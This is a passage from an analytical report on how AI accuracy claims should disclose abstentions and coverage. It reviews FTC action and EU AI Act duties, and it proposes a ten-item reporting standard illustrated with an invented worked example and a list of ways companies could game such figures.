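The order binds only Workado and its successors, lasts 20 years, and covers only products that detect AI-made content. Other American companies are subject to the law behind it, which bans deceptive practices in general terms, and they can use the case as a guide to how the FTC thinks. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

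### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European rule is more direct because it makes companies declare accuracy even if they don't advertise it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Publishing a hallucination rate does not make a general chatbot high-risk.

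The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. The National Law Review reports that the law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
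| Systems in regulated products, for example medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or mention abstentions. A provider could therefore argue that declaring "95%, measured on answered cases" complies, since it gives both an accuracy level and a metric.

Other parts of the Act weaken this argument. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities and the limitations of its performance, and declining 60% of cases is plainly a limitation. Recital 74, part of the Act's preamble, urges providers to present performance metrics free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements", though recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties. The Act is probably best read as requiring providers to disclose substantial abstention somewhere in the instructions, but not necessarily as a number or next to the accuracy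 figure.

Providers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to explain why the chosen metrics suit the system and to give its accuracy for the specific groups on whom it will be used. These accuracy figures could still miss unequal coverage. In the German hospital study of IDx-DR, older patients were harder to photograph. A system could leave far more old patients than young ones without a result, yet be equally accurate for the old and young patients who get one.

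Article 15 doesn't directly govern advertisements, because the instructions for use go to the organisation that operates the system. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading omissions in sales to consumers, but many buyers of high-risk systems are hospitals, employers and public bodies, which it does not protect in the same way.

### Guidance and draft standards

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, attributes much of the difficulty of applying these provisions to the Act's breadth, since one text has to fit very different techniques and uses. Other documents are supposed to supply the missing detail.

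Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a non-binding guide to the accuracy requirements. AESIA (2025) defines accuracy as the proportion of correct predictions among "the total predictions made", which, like the FTC's wording, could leave abstentions out of the denominator. The guide's annex of metrics has no abstention rate. Its "coverage error" is an unrelated measure of how well a system ranks possible labels.

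Some of AESIA's other advice in the guide would help. It asks providers to explain any decision thresholds they use, and recommends an interactive slider that shows accuracy at different thresholds. If a system abstains below a confidence threshold, the slider would show half of a risk-coverage curve. Adding the share of cases answered at each threshold would complete the curve. AESIA also wants a system to alert a person when it cannot guarantee its minimum accuracy. That is a form of abstention, but the guide includes no request to report how often it happens.

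A European standard on accuracy, still in draft as prEN 18229-4, will matter most. Once the EU formally adopts a standard under the Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. According to the Spanish guide, last revised in December 2025, Part 2 of the series was to cover both accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as transparency, and accuracy has become Part 4. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its project for Part 4 only on August 4, 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

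The public abstract on StandICT.eu describes the standard as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for accuracy in every sector, and mentions neither abstention nor coverage. An abstract that short is unlikely to list individual metrics, so the omission is weak evidence about the draft. If the final standard defines accuracy by "predictions made" and doesn't require providers to report coverage, a provider that declares 95% and leaves out the 60% of cases its system declined will have a respectable defence under Article 15. If it requires the number of cases submitted as well as the number answered, the provider will lose most of that defence.

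## What should a reporting standard for model abstentions require?

A reporting standard should require developers to fix the set of questions before the test and publish how many the system answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered. Readers can use these counts to calculate coverage and most of the accuracy figures that developers advertise. The other requirements proposed here make the counts harder to manipulate or easier to interpret.

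### The form, filled in for a "94% accurate" system

Suppose a company advertises a question-answering system as "94% accurate" after testing it on 1,000 questions. The system answered 564 correctly and 36 incorrectly, abstained on 340, and produced invalid output, such as a cut-off or unreadable reply, on 60. The advertised figure is 564 correct answers out of the 600 given. The company later forced the system to answer the other 400 questions, and it got 120 right.

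The standard has ten items. All the entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry for this system |
| --- | --- |
| Question set, fixed in advance | 1,000 answerable questions; list published before the test; none removed |
| Counts of each outcome, by question type | See the next table |
| Accuracy and coverage in one sentence | "94% accurate on the 60% of questions it answered" |
| Rates over all questions | Overall correct rate 56.4%; forced-answer accuracy 68.4% |
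| Source of the confidence threshold | 300 other questions, before the test |
| Comparison at matched coverage or a stated price for errors | At 60% coverage, a rival system is 96% accurate |
| Prompt, retries, grader and coding of abstentions | Prompt published in full; one attempt per question; AI grader matched human labels on 196 of 200 replies; hedged replies count as answers |
| Unanswerable questions, counted separately | 100 further questions: 70 declined, 30 answered |
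| What happens to declined cases | The customer's staff answer them |
| Item-level results | A file with the outcome and confidence score for each question |

The counts would look like this:

| | 600 factual questions | 400 multi-step questions | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 480 | 84 | 564 |
| Wrong | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Replied "I don't know" | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Answer withheld for low confidence | 45 | 135 | 180 |
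| Asked for clarification | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Refused on policy grounds | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Invalid output | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Coverage | 83.0% | 25.5% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 96.4% | 82.4% | 94.0% |
| Overall correct rate | 80.0% | 21.0% | 56.4% |

### The reasons for the ten items

Most of the other figures are shares of the question set, so the company has to fix the set before it sees any results. It can publish the list or, if the questions are confidential, a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. Moon hashed the plan for the study of stated thresholds before the main tests but got an outsider's timestamp only for a later record, made before grading, so readers have to take Moon's word for the earlier steps. A developer can avoid this by getting the timestamp before running the system on any of the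 questions. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, includes pre-registration, in which evaluators record their plan before they start testing. If a question turns out to have a faulty answer key, the company can leave it out of the scores but should still list it, along with the system's reply.

A report needs to break down the counts by question type because a single total can hide where a system fails. This system answers most of the factual questions but only a quarter of the multi-step ones, and a buyer with multi-step questions would get a right answer 21% of the time. Each kind of abstention needs its own row because the remedies differ. A longer output limit might let the system complete many cut-off replies, but it wouldn't change a policy refusal. Invalid outputs have their own row so that readers don't mistake garbled replies for caution.

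A reporting standard should require accuracy and coverage to appear in the same sentence, because people shorten what they quote. Coverage was one of three headline figures in the trial of IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, but later accounts still left it out. It is harder to leave out when the claim is worded as "94% accurate on the 60% of questions it answered".

The standard requires the overall correct rate (56.4% here) and forced-answer accuracy (68.4%), both calculated over all questions. The company can't raise the first by declining more questions, and the second helps readers judge the abstentions. The system got only 30% of the forced answers right, compared with 94% of the answers it gave freely, which favours the company because it shows that the system mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. A developer whose system abstains sensibly therefore has a reason to publish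 the forced answers.

A company that sets its confidence threshold on the test questions will partly fit the threshold to chance patterns in those questions. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union call tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and serious mistakes in getting a model to show what it can do. They suggest using 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings and 20–30% for the final test. Abstentions would further reduce the number of answers left to score. If 300 of 1,000 questions remained for the test and the system answered 60% of them, there would be 180 answers instead of 600, and the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 94% would widen from about 2 points either side to about 3.5. The Network calls this split a rule of thumb, and setting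 a single threshold probably takes far fewer questions than refining a prompt.

Systems should be compared at matched coverage because a system can look better just by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that even withholding answers at random lowers the share of all questions that a system gets wrong. If the company's system withheld half of its 600 answers at random, its wrong answers would fall from 36 to about 18, but it would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

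Suppose a rival answers 900 of the same 1,000 questions and gets 765 right, or 85%. With a stricter threshold, it answers 600 and gets 576 right, or 96%, so it is the more accurate system at 60% coverage. If neither system had an adjustable threshold, a buyer would have to weigh the harm of wrong answers against the benefit of right ones. The rival gives 201 more right answers and 99 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

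Test conditions can matter as much as the model. In Moon's experiments, adding one line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The form of the questions also matters, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows with a virology test. OpenAI reported that two of its models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right option. When the test's creators required every right option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The grader also needs checking. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that an AI judge may systematically misclassify refusals, and recommends that people check a sample.

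Unanswerable questions need a separate count because a customer's mix of questions will differ from the company's. The system declined 70% of the unanswerable questions and 34% of the answerable ones, so it can partly tell them apart, but it still answered 30 unanswerable questions. When the two sets are combined, one question in 11 is unanswerable and 564 of the system's 630 answers are right, which is 89.5% rather than 94%. With separate counts, customers can redo this calculation for their own mix.

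Customers also need to know what happens to the questions the model declines. In this case, their own staff must handle 400 of every 1,000 questions. If a second model takes over, the company should report how many questions the first model passes on and how accurate the two models are together.

With item-level results, readers can draw a risk-coverage curve, compare two systems question by question, or count hedged replies differently. The main argument against releasing them is contamination, in which later models train on published test questions and score higher than they should. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that evaluators withhold part of every test set, and says this would reduce the risk substantially only if that part is large. But a company can publish question numbers, outcomes and confidence scores without the questions. Readers could then check the arithmetic but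 not the grading, which a government institute or another trusted evaluator could check under a confidentiality agreement.

### Ways to get around the standard

The table shows four of the tricks a company could use to make its figures look better, each applied separately to the same system. The assumptions are that 100 of the 600 answers were hedged, that 80 of those hedged answers were right, and that the system, if asked again, would correctly answer 16 of the questions it got wrong and 60 of those it left unanswered.

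| | Accuracy on answered questions | Coverage | Overall correct rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tricks | 94.0% | 60.0% | 56.4% |
| Remove the multi-step questions before the test | 96.4% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Count hedged replies as answers only if they are right | 97.2% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Ask again and keep only the right answers | 97.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Relabel 100 declined questions as unanswerable | 94.0% | 66.7% | 62.7% |

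Publishing coverage does little to protect against most of these tricks, because three of the four raise coverage. The fourth, hedging, lowers it by only 2 points.

If a company publishes its list of questions in advance, readers can catch it removing hard questions later, but not leaving them out from the start. Running a public benchmark in full is a better safeguard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer that uses only some of a test's questions gets full credit only if it states how many the original had and how it chose among them. That rule would work equally well for accuracy claims. It can't help if the company wrote an easy test itself, though the breakdown by question type would give readers a hint.

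The hedging trick works because a reply such as "probably 1912, but I'm not certain" can be counted as either an answer or an abstention. A grader who knows whether 1912 is right can choose whichever raises accuracy. The standard should therefore require the grader to sort replies into answers and abstentions before seeing the answer key. The company can still choose a lenient or a strict rule. If all 100 hedged replies count as abstentions, accuracy rises to 96.8%, but coverage falls to 50% and the overall correct rate to 48.4%, so readers can see the tradeoff.

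Excluding ungradable replies can also inflate reported accuracy. In sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as good practice, graders exclude a question when they can't agree on a score, which removes 7% of responses. The sample discloses this, but the effect could be large. In the example of 600 answers with 36 errors, removing 7% would exclude 42 answers, more than the total number of errors, and graders probably disagree most often about doubtful answers. Under the proposed standard, ungradable replies count as invalid and stay in the denominator.

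Repeated attempts are harder to judge because they are sometimes legitimate. McCaslin and colleagues also give sample text in which evaluators generate five responses to each question and keep the one with the highest score. That makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities, which aim to find the most a model could do. But customers have no answer key for picking the best of five answers. If a system had a 21% chance of being right on each multi-step question, at least one of five independent attempts would be right 69% of the time.

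Retries are acceptable in an accuracy test if the company applies the same rule to every question and customers' software would do the same. Automatically repeating any cut-off reply meets these conditions, but repeating only wrong answers doesn't, because that requires knowing which answers were wrong. The company should also report how many first attempts failed.

A company can also run the whole test many times and publish only the best run, so the standard should require companies to report the number of runs and the average result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds a reason to publish results for each question in every run. Two systems can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time, and customers can plan around only the first system's failures.

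Relabelling works because some questions are ambiguous, and a company can nearly always find a fault in a question after its system has declined it. The company must therefore fix the labels in advance, as part of the list. If someone later finds a real fault in a question, the company should check every other question for it, including those the system answered correctly.

Tuning the threshold on the test questions is the hardest trick to detect, because the published counts are all true. Suppose 20 versions of a system are each 90% accurate on the questions they answer, and each answers 100 test questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% on average, by luck alone. Versions that differ only in their threshold share most of their answers, so they usually gain less from luck. Outsiders can't see how many versions a company tried, so a more reliable check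 is to test the system on questions the company has never had access to. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has started such a programme, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text.

The standard can't stop a company from inventing its counts or training its system on the test questions. An outside evaluator who repeats a sample of the test could catch invented counts, but would need new questions to detect training on the old ones.

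### What current frameworks already cover

Existing frameworks cover how evaluators run a test much better than they cover abstentions. The table compares the proposed items with two of the most detailed frameworks.

| Proposed item | International Network | McCaslin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question set fixed in advance | Partly: describes pre-registration as best practice | Partly: number of questions and how evaluators chose them |
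| Counts of each kind of abstention | No | Partly: extent of refusals, for full credit |
| Accuracy and coverage in one sentence | No | No |
| Overall correct rate and forced-answer accuracy | No | No |
| Threshold set on separate data | Yes, for prompts and settings in general | No |
| Matched coverage or a stated price for errors | No | No |
| Prompt, retries, grader and coding of abstentions | Yes, except the coding | Yes, except the coding |
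| Unanswerable questions, counted separately | No | Partly: how evaluators handled ambiguous questions |
| What happens to declined cases | No | No |
| Item-level results | Partly: evaluators keep full logs | Partly: one sample question and answer |

The frameworks have gaps on abstention because they were written to measure capability. The International Network's glossary defines a refusal as a model declining to answer because of its safeguards, so it has no term for "I don't know". Its guidance treats refusals mainly as an obstacle. Evaluators who want to measure a model's maximum capability may adjust their prompts to reduce refusals, provided they document each change. The result is close to forced-answer accuracy, but evaluators don't have to publish the figure from before the change.

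McCaslin and colleagues care about refusals for a different reason. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a refusal lowers the score and makes the model look safer than it may be once someone gets past its safeguards. In a claim about accuracy on answered questions, a refusal makes the model look better informed. Both kinds of report could correct the error by giving the number of refusals.

NIST is still developing its guidance. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the comment from Princeton University, the draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", to qualify their claims, and to decide how many times to run each question. The Princeton researchers criticise the draft for not covering confidence elicitation, which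 means asking a system how sure it is and comparing the reply with the outcome. Without some confidence score, nobody can draw a risk-coverage curve or compare an adjustable system with another at matched coverage.

Developers mostly report results in system cards, also called model cards, and the contents vary. Reed and colleagues compared three spring 2025 cards, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that all included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

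In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to make such results comparable by collecting them in a common format. Every score has a path from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" becomes a claim about accuracy on one part of a 500-question version of that benchmark, as measured by Artificial Analysis. The five-part outline of their framework doesn't mention abstention, but the format could easily accommodate it. "Accuracy on answered questions" and "overall correct rate" would be separate metrics, and the software could flag any result that included accuracy on answered questions without coverage.

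### Objections

The best reason to doubt that a new reporting checklist would work is the poor record of earlier ones. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work across teams and have seldom caught on. Their audit of about 102,000 published results supports this. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. When a developer and an outside organisation both reported a result, the outside organisation supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developer never did. Medical researchers have done better, but only about a third of studies in the largest survey followed the rule on indeterminate results.

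The counts, however, require almost no extra work. To calculate 94%, the company must already know that the system gave 600 answers and got 564 right, and its software has to record the other 400 replies in some form. Forcing answers to the 400 unanswered questions adds 40% to the number of queries, and someone has to check a sample of the grading by hand. Fully describing the test conditions is probably the most demanding item. Reed and colleagues found that at least one of the three developers had fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but that none had fully described how it prompted and set up its models.

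Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the burden of reporting by making every field optional and having software fill in what it can. Automation would help with reporting abstentions too, but coverage and the counts must be compulsory, even if the rest of the form is not. Otherwise, a company whose system declines 40% of questions would have an obvious reason to leave coverage blank, and readers couldn't tell that blank from the many left for innocent reasons.

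Any single score over all questions depends on how much credit an abstention gets, and a developer who knows which score readers will use can train a system to guess or abstain in whatever way raises it. Some readers will still want one number. Shinkins and colleagues saw this difficulty in medicine, where they expected many readers to skip an unfamiliar measure such as test yield and look only at sensitivity and specificity.

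A leaderboard should rank systems by a score with a stated penalty for errors, and show the counts next to it so that readers who disagree with the penalty can apply their own. It should never rank them by accuracy on answered questions, because a system could reach the top by answering only its ten easiest questions.

Finally, some systems can't be made to answer. A model may keep refusing on policy grounds whatever the instruction, and evaluators shouldn't try to defeat a refusal that protects people from harm. Outside testers also can't see answers that a company's software withholds. The standard therefore requires forced-answer accuracy only where it is possible to obtain, and a range otherwise. If the company had forced no answers, its forced-answer accuracy could be anywhere from 56.4%, with every unanswered question counted as wrong, to 96.4%, with every one counted as right. If it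 had obtained answers to 350 of the 400 unanswered questions and 105 were right, the range would be 66.9% to 71.9%.

The company has no excuse for leaving out the 180 answers its own software withheld, since the system had already produced them. Reporting is harder for models trained to abstain, because the decision happens inside the model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* found that retraining one such system, TruthRL, with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. The developer of such a model can't publish a risk-coverage curve, but it can still publish the counts.

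### A minimum version for headlines

An advertisement or a news headline has no room for ten items. The minimum should be the shares of questions that the system got right, got wrong and left unanswered, with the number of questions:

"Right on 56% of 1,000 questions, wrong on 4%, no answer on 40%."

This avoids the word "accurate", which readers could interpret in several ways. If someone cuts everything after the first figure, the remaining "right on 56%" is still true of the whole test and doesn't overstate the system's performance. A company that would rather advertise 94% can use the sentence from the form, "94% accurate on the 60% of questions it answered". Either version should link to the completed form.

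Companies whose systems answer nearly everything could reasonably leave coverage out of the headline. When coverage is at least 99%, accuracy on answered questions is at most one percentage point higher than the overall correct rate, a difference smaller than the margin of error on most tests. This exemption should not apply to claims about detecting something rare. In the American study of prenatal DNA screening, the test failed for only 3% of women, but that group included roughly a fifth of the affected pregnancies.
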